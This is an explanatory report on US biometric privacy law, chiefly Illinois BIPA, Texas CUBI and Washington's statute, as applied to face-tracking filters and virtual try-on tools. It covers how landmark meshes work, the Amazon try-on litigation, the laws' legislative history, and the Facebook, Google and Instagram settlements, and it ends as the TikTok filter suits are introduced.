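# Biometric consent for face-tracking filters and virtual try-on tools under US state law and the FTC

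## How face-tracking products read a face and who enforces the law

Face-tracking filters and virtual try-on tools find a face in a camera image, locate its features and draw something on top, such as cat ears, eyeliner or glasses. Social media apps offer the filters for fun, and shops offer the try-on tools to sell makeup and eyewear. Both have to measure the user's face, which can bring a company under privacy law in the United States. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) protects a "scan of hand or face geometry" and requires companies to get written consent before collecting one. Texas has its own statute, known as CUBI, on the capture or use of biometric identifiers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

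Much of the legal argument depends on what the software does with a face, and the public record is unusually detailed for one product, Amazon's try-on feature. Two shoppers, Tanya Svoboda and Antonella Ortiz Colosi, sued Amazon under BIPA over the feature, and the evidence the two sides exchanged shows much of how it works.

### Trying on a lipstick at Amazon

Amazon has used two virtual try-on programs, one it built itself and one it licensed from ModiFace, which the cosmetics group L'Oréal owns. In *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc*, Judge Scudder (2025), writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, found that the two work in much the same way. A shopper on a phone taps a "try on" button on the product page, and the first time she does so Amazon asks for permission to use the camera. She then chooses live mode, which puts the product on moving video of her face,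 photo mode, which puts it on a still picture, or model mode, which shows it on a professional model.

In March 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc. et al* to go ahead on behalf of all Illinois users, and the trial judge described how the try-on technology works. For lipstick, Amazon's in-house program uses the shopper's phone to find about 20 two-dimensional points, called facial landmarks, along the edge of the lips. Amazon then sends the phone the product's shade and gloss level, and the phone paints the colour inside the outline. For glasses, the phone looks for landmarks around the eyes and nose. On this account, the product data travels to the phone and the face data stays there, which is consistent with the pop-up Amazon shows first-time users of the in-house program, which reads "All information remains on your device."

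ModiFace's program covers lip liner, eye shadow, eyeliner and hair colour. The court could describe how it works only in outline because the exact process is ModiFace's intellectual property.

After a shopper closes the try-on tool, Amazon keeps usage records alongside the billing address on her account. If she has signed in or added a ModiFace-tested product to her cart, Amazon also records her IP address, from which a contractor estimates her location. These records show that a try-on happened and roughly where. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon also captured and stored facial geometry, and no court has yet decided whether it did.

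The records are also incomplete. Svoboda testified that she tried lipstick shades on her own photo in 2020, but her only entries in the ModiFace data are for model mode. Amazon logs accounts rather than people, and families share phones. Even so, the district court counted at least 163,738 people who had used the feature in Illinois.

### From twenty points to a full mesh

Twenty points are enough to track a pair of lips, but an effect that covers the whole face needs a mesh, a net of connected points that bends with the skin. *Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used design from Google, a neural network that places 468 points on a face using an ordinary phone camera and no depth sensor. Google's engineers chose the points by hand for makeup, accessories and visual effects, and packed them more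 densely where faces vary most and where viewers notice errors.

A small, fast detector first scans the whole frame and returns a box around the face and a few landmarks, such as the eye centres and the tip of the nose. The software rotates the box until the line between the eyes is level, crops it and shrinks it to 256 by 256 pixels, or 128 by 128 in the lighter versions. From this crop, a second network outputs three coordinates for every point in a mesh of the face, together with the probability that the crop contains a face. On video, the software can use the last mesh to position the next crop, so the detector runs again only when that probability drops too low.

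Camera noise and small changes in light shift each predicted point slightly, which would make the points jitter. Kartynnik and colleagues therefore smoothed every coordinate over a short window of recent frames, heavily when the face is still and lightly when it moves fast, so that the makeup does not lag behind the head. As published, the method needs coordinates from only a few frames at a time. A company that keeps a user's mesh for longer does so for some reason other than drawing the effect.

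The mesh is good but not exact. On 1,700 test images, the full model's points were off from the reference positions by an average of 3.96% of the distance between the eyes, or about 2.5 mm on a face whose eyes are 63 mm apart. Eleven trained annotators who marked the same 58 images differed from one another by 2.56%. These figures exclude depth, which is less accurate. The network learned depth only from synthetic faces, and the engineers said the values are not metrically accurate, though they look plausible enough for virtual glasses. The full model is fast, taking 2.5 milliseconds per frame on an iPhone XS, a 2018 phone.

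Developers no longer have to build face tracking themselves. Google's *Face Landmarker*, a free toolkit, returns 478 three-dimensional landmarks for each face. It can also return 52 expression scores, such as how far the jaw is open or the left brow lowered, and a four-by-four matrix that describes how the head is positioned relative to a standard face. ARCore, Google's toolkit for augmented reality apps, still supplies a 468-point mesh for try-ons and filters. Apple instead fits a generic face model to the "dimensions, shape, and current expression" of the face in view. That difference could matter in a privacy dispute because a face's proportions, unlike its expression, stay much the same for years.

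### Finding a face and knowing whose it is

People use "facial recognition" loosely for all of this, and official usage is not much tidier. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reported that developers, lawmakers and academics have no agreed definition. Four operations are worth keeping apart:

- Detection finds out whether an image contains a face, and where.
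- Tracking follows the face and its landmarks from frame to frame. A lipstick try-on on live video needs detection and tracking and nothing more.
- Analysis estimates something about the person, such as age, sex or mood. The expression scores in Google's toolkit come close to this, even if a filter uses them only to make a cartoon dog stick out its tongue.
- Recognition links a face to an identity, either by checking it against one known face, as when a phone unlocks, or by searching a database for a match.

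The FTC drew similar lines in a 2012 staff report, which treated estimating age and sex, reading emotions and matching faces as separate uses.

Recognition needs a different kind of data. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that a recognition program converts a picture of a face into a template, a string of numbers that many lawyers call a faceprint. The program then compares two templates and computes a similarity score. Developers train its neural network on pictures of many people, from tens of thousands to tens of millions, until photos of the same person score high against each other regardless of light, angle or expression, and photos of different people score low.

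By contrast, the coordinates in a landmark mesh change whenever the user turns her head or smiles, because the software has to track where her lips are. Kartynnik and colleagues did not train their network to tell one person from another.

Facial landmarks can still carry some information about identity. The first computer face recognition system, which Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues began in the mid-1960s, compared people by 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, between landmarks that human operators had marked on photographs. One of the main disputes in the try-on lawsuits is whether a modern face mesh carries enough of this information to identify anyone.

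Templates are the more sensitive data. The National Academies warned that an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into an image resembling the original face, and that templates can reveal traits such as sex.

### On the phone or on a server

Suppliers of try-on tools stress that processing happens on the user's device. Fittingbox, which makes eyewear try-on software, says its program detects a face without identifying it, processes the image live in the shopper's browser and keeps only usage statistics. Perfect Corp., a makeup try-on supplier, tells users that photos stay on their device and never reach its servers. The department store chain Macy's, in its *Virtual Try-On Privacy Notice*, promises to ask for consent before scanning a face and to delete the scan when the customer closes the tool. Shoppers have no easy way to check these companies' claims.

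Newer tools that generate a whole picture work differently. To see a dress on her own body with Google's clothing try-on, a shopper uploads a photo, which Google saves for next time unless she deletes it. Google therefore holds an image of the user, which the maker of an on-device lipstick tool may never do. Google states that it neither collects nor stores biometric data in the process and does not train its models on the photo. Lawsuits over uploaded photos have begun, including a proposed class action filed in Illinois in October 2026 over face photos that users give the Grok chatbot to edit (Law360, *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*).

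Whether the face coordinates leave the phone matters because BIPA's duties fall on a company that collects or possesses biometric data. If the coordinates stay on the phone, the company can argue that it did neither. Plaintiffs answer that the company's software took the scan and that the company decided what the software would do with it.

### Who can bring a case

Three kinds of enforcer bring cases over face data, and they have different powers.

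Private individuals can sue under BIPA. A company that possesses biometric data must publish how long it keeps the data and when it destroys it. Before collecting any, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. A person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees, without proving financial loss.

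State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, sue on behalf of the public. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce CUBI, so a Texan who objects to a filter can complain to that office but cannot sue under the statute. Any penalty goes to the state.

The FTC can act anywhere in the country, but Section 5 has no rule specific to faces, so the agency has to show that a practice was unfair or deceptive. A broken promise is the simplest case. If a company told users that their face data stayed on their phones and then copied it to a server, the FTC could charge it with deception even if the data did not count as biometric under any state's law.

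Private suits drive most enforcement in Illinois, and their procedure explains much of why the law remains unsettled. The company usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, and the judge decides whether the facts in the complaint, if true, would amount to a violation. Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring filed such a motion in a suit over Ring's Familiar Faces feature. Kimery (2026) reported in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that they argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that the system processed their own faces, and that general state laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised. A judge can settle the second argument early because it is a question of law, but questions of fact have to wait for evidence. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over an eyewear try-on tool because the lower court had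 dismissed it too soon, as Law360 reported in *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

A case that survives may become a class action, in which one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. The judge must first certify the class by finding, among other things, that the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones and that a single case is better than many. In the Amazon suit, the shared questions include whether the face data is biometric and whether Amazon collected it. The main individual question is whether each user was in Illinois at the time. Amazon argued that some users had understood the tool and chosen to use it anyway, but Judge Scudder treated consent as a shared question too, because every user clicked the same button.

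Few people would bring such a case alone. Svoboda and Colosi reported spending more than $100,000 on expert study of the software, and could win at most $5,000 per violation. In a certified class action, damages for one negligent violation for each of the 163,738 users the district court counted would total about $164 million, although judges can reduce an excessive award.

At that point both sides have reason to settle. The company avoids a verdict of unknown size, and the plaintiffs avoid the risk that, after years of work, a court decides a lip outline is not a scan of face geometry. A judge must approve a class settlement as fair to the members but does not decide whether the company broke the law, which the company usually denies. Cases by attorneys general and the FTC also often end without a trial, in a payment or promises about future conduct. As a result, a company designing a new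 filter can find settlement amounts more easily than rulings on whether similar products broke the law.

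## 2008 to 2017: Illinois, Texas and Washington pass biometric laws

BIPA began with the collapse of Solidus Networks, a San Francisco start-up whose Pay By Touch service let people pay for groceries with a fingerprint. The service reached 204 Jewel and Jewel-Osco stores in January 2006, according to Convenience Store News' *Pay By Touch Cuts Biometric Services*. Ten Shell petrol stations around Chicago began testing it in November 2007. American Banker's *Fingers Pointed at Pay By Touch* explained that a Shell customer enrolled by placing a finger on a reader at a kiosk, and that the system stored data computed from the print.

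Solidus filed for bankruptcy protection on 14 December 2007. It announced in a statement carried by Finextra (2008) that biometric payments would stop at the end of 19 March 2008. Multichannel Merchant's *Solidus Shuts Down Pay By Touch Service* reported that more than 4 million shoppers had used the system by then. Within about a week, Supply Chain Digest (2008) asked where the fingerprint data had gone and whether another company could buy it.

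On 30 May 2008 Representative Kathy Ryg presented Senate Bill 2400, which became BIPA, to the Illinois House. She said that a California bankruptcy court had approved the sale of the Pay By Touch database, and that thousands of customers were "wondering what will become of their biometric and financial data." She knew of no opposition, and the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) records no questions from other members before they passed the bill by 113 votes to 0. The law took effect on 3 October 2008.

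The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) explains in its findings that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. Someone whose biometric data leaks therefore "has no recourse" and faces a higher risk of identity theft.

### What BIPA covers

BIPA protects two kinds of data. A biometric identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry," and nothing else. Biometric information is data in any form that a company derives from one of those identifiers and that is "used to identify an individual." A numerical code that a shop computes from a customer's fingerprint to recognise her at the till would qualify.

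In Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, only the definition of biometric information contains the words "used to identify an individual." An earlier Senate version defined an identifier as any "indelible personal physical characteristic" that can uniquely identify someone or place them at a particular spot at a particular time, and gave scans of "facial geometry, or facial recognition" as examples. Under that wording, a lipstick retailer could have argued that a few points around the lips cannot single anyone out. The enacted list of identifiers does not state such a test, but a retailer can still argue that an "identifier" must be able to identify, and that the act's findings refer to traits "biologically unique to the individual."

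The Act's exclusions also led to disputes over photographs. Biometric identifiers do not include photographs, written signatures, tattoo descriptions, or physical descriptions such as height and eye colour. Biometric information does not include anything derived from those excluded items. The Act has no such rule for identifiers, so it is unclear whether it covers measurements that software takes from a face in a photograph. A company can argue that the measurements are excluded because they come from a photograph, while the person pictured can argue that a scan of face geometry is a listed identifier whatever its source. By 2017 users had filed several proposed class actions over uploaded photographs, including one against the photo site Shutterfly.

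The law also excludes information captured "from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A separate clause excludes X-rays, MRI scans and similar medical images. Sellers of glasses later relied on the health care exclusion when customers sued over virtual try-on tools.

BIPA applies to private entities, including individuals and companies. The earlier Senate version also covered state agencies and schools, but lawmakers dropped them. Banks covered by the federal financial privacy law are exempt, and so are contractors while they work for the state or a local government.

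### The duties in sections 15(a) to 15(e)

Section 15(b) is the consent rule, and it applies before a company collects, captures, buys or "otherwise" obtains biometric data. The company must take three steps:

1. Tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing a biometric identifier or biometric information.
2. Tell the person in writing the specific purpose, and how long it will collect, store and use the data.
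3. Receive a written release from the person or a legally authorised representative.

The 2008 Act defined a written release as "informed written consent" or, at work, a release that an employee signs as a condition of the job. Lawmakers added electronic signatures to the definition in 2024. A pop-up that only asks for access to the camera would fail the first two steps, because it does not mention face data, its purpose or how long it will be kept and used.

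The other four duties bind a company that is "in possession" of biometric data. Under section 15(a), it must publish a written policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying the data when the initial purpose has been satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. For a try-on tool, the purpose will usually be satisfied before the three years are up. If the only purpose is to show a shade on the shopper's lips, that purpose ends when she closes the tool. The company must follow its policy unless a valid warrant or subpoena requires otherwise.

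Section 15(c) bans selling, leasing, trading or otherwise profiting from a person's biometric data, even with the person's consent. Section 15(d) allows disclosure only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other sensitive records, such as PINs and account numbers.

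"Any person aggrieved" by a violation may sue. From the start, a winning plaintiff could recover the Act's fixed sum of $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if those were higher. The plaintiff could also claim expert costs and ask for an injunction. It was unclear from the 2008 text whether a second scan of the same face was a second violation. In 2024 lawmakers limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

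### CUBI, in force in Texas before BIPA

CUBI took its familiar form in 2009, but most of it is older than BIPA. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers*, which took effect on 1 September 2001, already contained the definition, the consent rule and the $25,000 penalty. The cost of a fingerprint scanning system had fallen from $2,000 per workstation to below $300 in a few years, according to University of Houston Law Center's *Protecting Biometrics Identifiers*. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis H.B. 678* (2001) predicted that biometrics would replace passwords in transactions.

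In April 2009, a general cleanup of Texas business laws moved the rule to its present place, section 503.001 of the *Business and Commerce Code*. A second bill that year, effective on 1 September, changed the rule's substance. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 3186*, the bill was motivated by concern about identity theft, since a thief with a record of someone's biometric identifier could impersonate that person in business.

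The Texas definition is close to the Illinois one. It lists a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "record of hand or face geometry." CUBI does not exclude photographs. Before capturing an identifier "for a commercial purpose," which the statute does not define, a person or company must inform the individual and receive consent. The company does not have to get the consent in writing, state a purpose or time period, or publish a retention policy.

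Texas's 2009 bill also made holders destroy biometric identifiers. They must act reasonably quickly, with an outer limit of one year from the date when the purpose of the collection expires. If an employer collected it for security, the law presumes that the purpose expires when the person leaves the job. A retailer that treats closing the try-on tool as the end of the purpose therefore has up to a year to destroy the identifier in Texas, but its Illinois policy must tie destruction to the end of the purpose.

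Texas became stricter than Illinois on disclosure, though. Until 2009 a company could disclose a biometric identifier if the individual consented. Since then, consent has allowed disclosure only to identify the individual if they disappear or die. In Illinois, a shop that licenses a try-on tool and sends face data to the supplier can ask customers to agree to the transfer. In Texas, if the data is a biometric identifier, the customer's consent does not permit the transfer, and the shop needs another exception, such as completing a payment the customer requested.

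The Texas attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Texas has since amended the statute again, and the changes include exemptions for artificial intelligence that took effect in 2026.

### How Washington narrowed its bill in 2017

Washington's legislature had these laws as models but passed a much weaker one. Its *House Bill 1493* (2017), as introduced in January, would have required a business to both give clear notice and obtain consent before enrolling a biometric identifier in a database. That version did not exclude photographs or video.

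At the House committee's hearing on 31 January, only two of the bill's sponsors, Jeff Morris and Mark Harmsworth, spoke for it. Retail, technology and general business associations opposed it, as did the state's sheriffs and police chiefs. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1493* (2017) summarises the opponents' arguments that collecting biometric data by itself causes no harm, that private citizens should not be able to sue, and that the bill should exempt photos and video surveillance.

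Two weeks later the committee adopted the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1493* (2017), which gave the opponents most of what they wanted. A business could comply by giving notice, obtaining consent, or offering a way to prevent later commercial use. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The new definition of a biometric identifier excluded any "physical or digital photograph, video or audio recording or data generated therefrom." That exclusion did more than any other edit to take face software out of the bill, but the staff's list of the main changes omits it.

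The House passed the bill by 81 votes to 17 and the Senate by 37 to 12, and the law took effect on 23 July 2017. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report ESHB 1493* (2017) summarises testimony that some technology companies were neutral and none supported the bill.

Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017), the enacted text, is narrow. It defines an identifier as data from automatic measurements of a biological characteristic "that is used to identify a specific individual." To "enroll" an identifier, a business must capture it, convert it into a reference template and store it in a database that matches it to that individual. The consent rule applies only if the business enrolls the identifier for a "commercial purpose," which means selling or disclosing it to a third party for marketing unrelated goods or services. Security uses are exempt. A business may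 keep the data for as long as is reasonably necessary to provide the service, obey the law or guard against fraud, with no fixed deadline.

The drafting is inconsistent. The statement of intent still refers to both giving notice and obtaining consent, as the January bill did. The definition lists voiceprints as an example of an identifier but excludes data generated from audio recordings, which companies would normally use to make voiceprints.

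Washington's list of examples does not include face geometry. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, in *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact Biometric Privacy Law*, thought it unclear whether the law covered face scans and suggested that the omission might be a response to the Illinois photo lawsuits. Covington, in *Washington Becomes the Third State with a Biometric Law* (2017), expected the law's exclusion of photos and videos to limit its use against facial recognition. Covington's reading is safer because nearly all software that measures faces starts from a photo or video.

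At the end of 2017 the three laws compared as follows.

| | Illinois (BIPA) | Texas (CUBI) | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face data covered | A "scan" of face geometry; photographs excluded | A "record" of face geometry, captured for a commercial purpose | Data used to identify a specific person and enrolled in a database for a commercial purpose; data generated from photographs or video excluded |
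| Form of consent | Written notice of the collection, its purpose and its length, then a written release | Notice and consent before capture, in any form | Notice, or consent, or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Deletion deadline | When the purpose is satisfied, or within 3 years of the last interaction, whichever is first | A reasonable time, at most 1 year after the purpose expires | No fixed date; no longer than reasonably necessary |
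| Who may sue | Any "person aggrieved" | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum per violation | $5,000, or actual damages if higher, plus lawyers' fees ($1,000 if negligent) | $25,000 penalty | $2,000 penalty |

Washington's $2,000 penalty comes from its general consumer protection law. The state Attorney General's Office sought to raise it to $7,500, noting that $2,000 was worth only about $300 in 1970 dollars.

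### One lipstick try-on in three states

Suppose a shopper opens a cosmetics retailer's page on her phone in late 2017 and taps "try on." The tool finds about 20 points around her lips on live video, paints a shade inside them and discards the coordinates when she closes the page. The retailer has published no retention policy and shows her no notice. She agrees only to the phone's request to use the camera.

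An Illinois shopper who sues a retailer over a virtual try-on tool must show that the outline of her lips is a scan of face geometry, and that the retailer captured or otherwise obtained it even though her own phone did the calculation. Both points are hard to prove, and the text of BIPA doesn't settle either. If she proves them, the rest of her section 15(b) claim is easy to prove because the retailer skipped all three steps the section requires. She could recover $1,000 for negligence or $5,000 for recklessness. She could add a claim under section 15(a) for the missing policy, but only if the retailer ever possessed the coordinates of her lips. In 2017 the retailer could also argue that a shopper who had lost nothing was not "aggrieved," a word the Act does not define, but courts have since rejected that argument.

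In Texas the retailer has an extra argument, because CUBI covers a "record" of face geometry, and coordinates that vanish within seconds may not be one. It could also argue that she consented by tapping the button, since CUBI does not require written consent. That argument is weak if she was never told that the tool would measure her face. If it fails, the attorney general could seek up to $25,000.

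The retailer has almost certainly not broken Washington's law. The coordinates come from video, they do not identify the shopper, and the retailer stores no template. It uses them to sell her the lipstick she was looking at, which is not a "commercial purpose" as the law defines it. The retailer might lose the first point if a court decided that a live camera feed is not a "recording," but it would win on the others.

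The gap widens with the number of customers. If 1,000 shoppers each tried on one lipstick, and the courts found one violation per shopper, the retailer would face $1 million to $5 million in Illinois, up to $25 million in Texas and nothing in Washington. If the retailer also computed a face template from the video and used it to recognise the shopper on her next visit, it would face much greater legal risk in Illinois and Texas. Little would change in Washington, where it could still cite the video exclusion and the fact that it was not selling her data.

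### Why nobody was thinking about filters

Lawmakers in all three states were worried about identification. Texas lawmakers expected fingerprints and voiceprints to replace passwords. Illinois lawmakers were concerned about a bankrupt company's fingerprint database, and BIPA's findings refer to "financial transactions and security screenings." Ryg did not mention faces when she presented the bill. Face geometry was listed as one more trait that a bank or shop might use to check someone's identity, and the Senate's earlier version placed it next to "facial recognition." Face filters did not become popular on phones until the mid-2010s, so the Illinois and Texas legislatures had no reason to ask whether drawing on a face was different from recognising it.

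Face filters were common by 2017, when Washington's legislators passed their law, but the staff summaries of the House and Senate hearings mention neither filters nor virtual try-on. GeekWire quoted Morris as wanting to keep people's characteristics out of "the junk-mail culture," and the bill's statement of intent is directed at businesses that can attribute biometric data to "a specific uniquely identified individual." A virtual lipstick tool that does not identify its user is far from what that statement describes.

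This history helps companies argue that the Illinois legislature did not mean to regulate filters. It is not conclusive, because the legislature also found that "the full ramifications of biometric technology are not fully known." That sentence was not in the earlier Senate version, and it suggests lawmakers expected uses they could not foresee. They also had the option of a definition tied to unique identification and enacted a plain list instead. When Illinois amended BIPA in 2024, lawmakers changed the rules on signatures and damages but left face geometry on the list exactly as it appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2017).

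## 2015 to 2023: Photo tagging, face filters and the first large settlements

The first major test of BIPA came from photo tagging on Facebook. Users could already tag friends in a picture, which added each friend's name and a link to their profile. In 2010 Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which proposed the names. *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how it worked. The software measured each face in an uploaded photo, including the distances between the eyes, nose and ears, and looked for a match among Facebook's stored face templates. Facebook kept templates for users who had been tagged at least once, had not opted out and met certain other criteria.

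Illinois users began suing Facebook in 2015. One of the first complaints was filed on 21 April, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*. The users said Facebook had collected and stored scans of their face geometry without a written release or the retention schedule that BIPA requires. The two sides agreed to move the cases from Illinois to a federal court in San Francisco, where Judge James Donato heard them. Facebook first argued that its user agreement, which chose California law, ruled out any claim under an Illinois statute. After a hearing, Donato decided that Illinois law applied.

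### Photographs and servers

BIPA's list of biometric identifiers excludes photographs, and Facebook argued that it made its face templates only from photographs. Judge Donato rejected the argument in 2016, reading "photographs" to mean paper prints, not digital files. In 2017 Judge Edmond Chang, in Chicago, refused to dismiss a similar suit over Google Photos because he found that BIPA does not limit how a company takes a scan. Chang's reasoning holds up better, because digital cameras were already common when Illinois passed BIPA in 2008 and the Act does not mention paper.

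Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they decided only that a scan made from a photograph can fall under BIPA, not whether Facebook or Google had made one. The Ninth Circuit quoted the photograph exclusion in a footnote but did not rule on it. In 2021, Donato still considered it a jury question whether Facebook's software collected a "scan" of "face geometry" or merely used photographs.

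Facebook's second defence was that it had scanned the photos and made the templates outside Illinois. None of its six US data centres was in the state, and an Illinois statute normally applies only to events that happen "primarily and substantially" there. Facebook also argued that a class action was unworkable because a court would need to hold a small trial for every user to find out where that person was when a friend took, uploaded or tagged the photo.

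The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It found it reasonable to infer that the legislature meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity happened in another state. It also treated the location of the violation as a single question for the whole class. If the violation happened where people used Facebook, everyone in the class had a claim. If it happened where the servers made the templates, the trial judge could decide for everyone at once whether BIPA reached that far. The appeals court did not choose between the two locations, so Donato included the servers among the issues for trial.

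### Suing without proof of harm

Facebook's third defence was that nobody had been hurt. It argued that the plaintiffs therefore could not sue under BIPA, which requires a "person aggrieved", or in federal court, which requires a concrete injury.

While Facebook's appeal was pending, the Illinois Supreme Court interpreted the word "aggrieved" in a case against the theme park company Six Flags, which stored season-pass holders' fingerprints to check their identity at the gate. The plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old pass holder, according to Thompson Coburn's *'Aggrieved Persons' can bring suit under Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2019). She alleged that Six Flags still held his data although he had not returned. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused it, and a lower appeals court had ruled against her.

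The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). It held that a company denies a person a legal right when it breaks one of the rules in section 15, and that this is enough to make the person "aggrieved." The court reasoned that lawmakers meant to protect biometric data before anyone could compromise it, partly by exposing careless companies to substantial liability, and that making people wait for identity theft before they could sue would defeat that purpose. The same reasoning applies to a try-on shopper who has lost nothing.

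*Rosenbach* interpreted an Illinois statute, but the US Constitution limits which cases federal courts can hear. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to decide separately whether BIPA protects a real interest rather than just imposing paperwork, and whether Facebook's alleged conduct harmed that interest. It answered yes to both. It contrasted the case with one in which a car park broke federal law by printing a customer's full card expiry date on his receipt, which nobody else saw. The court said that creating face templates without consent was the very harm BIPA targets. A template could identify a person among the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day, might one day identify them in street surveillance footage, or could unlock their phone.

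Facebook also objected that a class action could produce ruinous damages. The court replied that nothing in BIPA's text or history suggested that lawmakers wanted to avoid large awards. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal.

In December 2018 Google defeated the Google Photos suit in federal court because the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury, but this did not end the dispute, as Google and the plaintiffs' *Settlement Agreement* (2022) recounts. On 24 January 2019 the plaintiffs appealed and also filed the same claims in an Illinois state court, where the federal constitutional requirement of concrete injury does not apply. The next day, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach* that plaintiffs did not have to show harm. By December 2020, after two new federal appeals rulings, Google was asking the federal judge to undo its own victory on the consent claim, probably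 because a federal defeat for the plaintiffs would only have sent the case to state court, where they no longer had to show harm.

### Facebook's $650 million

Facebook agreed to settle for $550 million in early 2020, three days before a hearing to set a trial date, but Donato rejected the deal. He objected to the size of the discount on BIPA's statutory damages, to promises that did not seem to require Facebook to change much, to the breadth of the claims that users would give up, and to how they would be notified. Facebook added $100 million, and Donato gave final approval on 26 February 2021 (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021).

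The class was Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a face template after 7 June 2011. About 22% of them claimed, compared with the usual 4% to 9% in consumer cases. Facebook notified users in its app. On the advice of a behavioural economist, the claims website made anyone who tried to leave without claiming click a button to confirm they understood that their share would go to other people. By mid-December 2020, users had filed 1,571,608 claim forms, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Reaches $650 Million Settlement in Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

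Donato said claimants would receive at least $345 each. Subtracting the $97.5 million in lawyers' fees recorded in Orrick's *Court approves $650 million biometric privacy class action settlement* (2021) leaves about $352 per claim form before smaller costs, which is consistent with his figure. CPO Magazine later reported that some people received as much as $425.

Some users thought the settlement was too small, arguing that even a 15% chance of winning at trial made the case worth about $1.88 billion. Donato said the 15% was "pulled out of thin air" and listed the issues on which the class could still lose: the arguments about the servers and the photographs, whether users had consented, and whether Facebook had believed in good faith that it was obeying the law. He also warned that a verdict in the billions might be so disproportionate to the harm that it would raise constitutional problems.

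Facebook promised to turn off its face recognition setting for every user who had not opted in, and a product manager testified that it would do this worldwide. It also promised to delete class members' templates unless they gave express consent after a separate explanation, and to delete the templates of members who had been inactive for three years. The settlement would have let Facebook keep templates for people who consented, but in November 2021 its parent company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it was shutting down face recognition on Facebook and would delete more than a billion templates. Texas sued Meta over the same tagging system three months later.

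### Google Photos and Instagram

The next settlement over face recognition concerned Face Grouping, the feature that sorts a Google Photos library by the people in it. The class covered Illinois residents who appeared in a photograph in Google Photos between 1 May 2015 and 25 April 2022. It therefore included people who had never used the service and whom Google had no obvious chance to ask for consent. Google denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $100 million. Judge Anna Loftus of the Cook County circuit court approved the deal on 28 September 2022, according to *$100 Million Google Photos Settlement* (2023), an account by Bursor & Fisher, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

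More than 418,600 people had filed claims in the Google settlement by 9 September, about two weeks before the deadline. According to the case summary *Class Action Looks to Cover Illinois Residents Whose Faces Were Scanned*, the plaintiffs' lawyers then expected each claimant to receive about $142. They had first estimated $200 to $400. NBC Chicago's *Everything To Know About The Google Class-Action Settlement For Illinois Residents* put fees and costs at $35 million. Any later claims would have lowered the payment further.

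The first Facebook deal would also have covered Instagram, which Facebook owned. Donato questioned this because Instagram did not use Tag Suggestions, and the two sides removed Instagram from the deal, so Illinois users could sue over it separately. Proskauer notes that they filed their complaint in June 2023, after mediation with Meta had begun. The complaint concerned face recognition, which Meta had ended on Instagram in November 2021, not Instagram's face effects. Meta maintained that the system was not "facial recognition" as the law defines it, but agreed to pay $68.5 million.

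ProgramBusiness' *Instagram Agrees to Pay $68.5 Million in Illinois Biometric Privacy Settlement* gives the plaintiffs' estimate that 4 million people could claim. The class covered anyone who used Instagram in Illinois between 10 August 2015 and 16 August 2023. Payments went out on 7 June 2024 (CBS News, 2024), and many people received about $32, according to Outlook India's *Illinois Instagram Users Get $32 Payouts In Landmark $68 Million BIPA Settlement*. At that rate, the $68.5 million fund could have paid at most about 2.1 million claimants, and fewer after legal fees.

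### The claim moves to filters

In the tagging cases, the companies used face data to identify people in photos. The suits against TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested whether BIPA also covered apps that measure a face to add visual effects to it.

TikTok users can add visual effects to the videos they record. Lawyers began investigating in 2018 whether the app's camera was collecting users' facial data, and the first suit followed in November 2019. The combined complaint alleged that TikTok collected scans of users' faces without consent and passed or sold the data to third parties. It also made many claims unrelated to faces, such as that TikTok collected location data and unposted videos.

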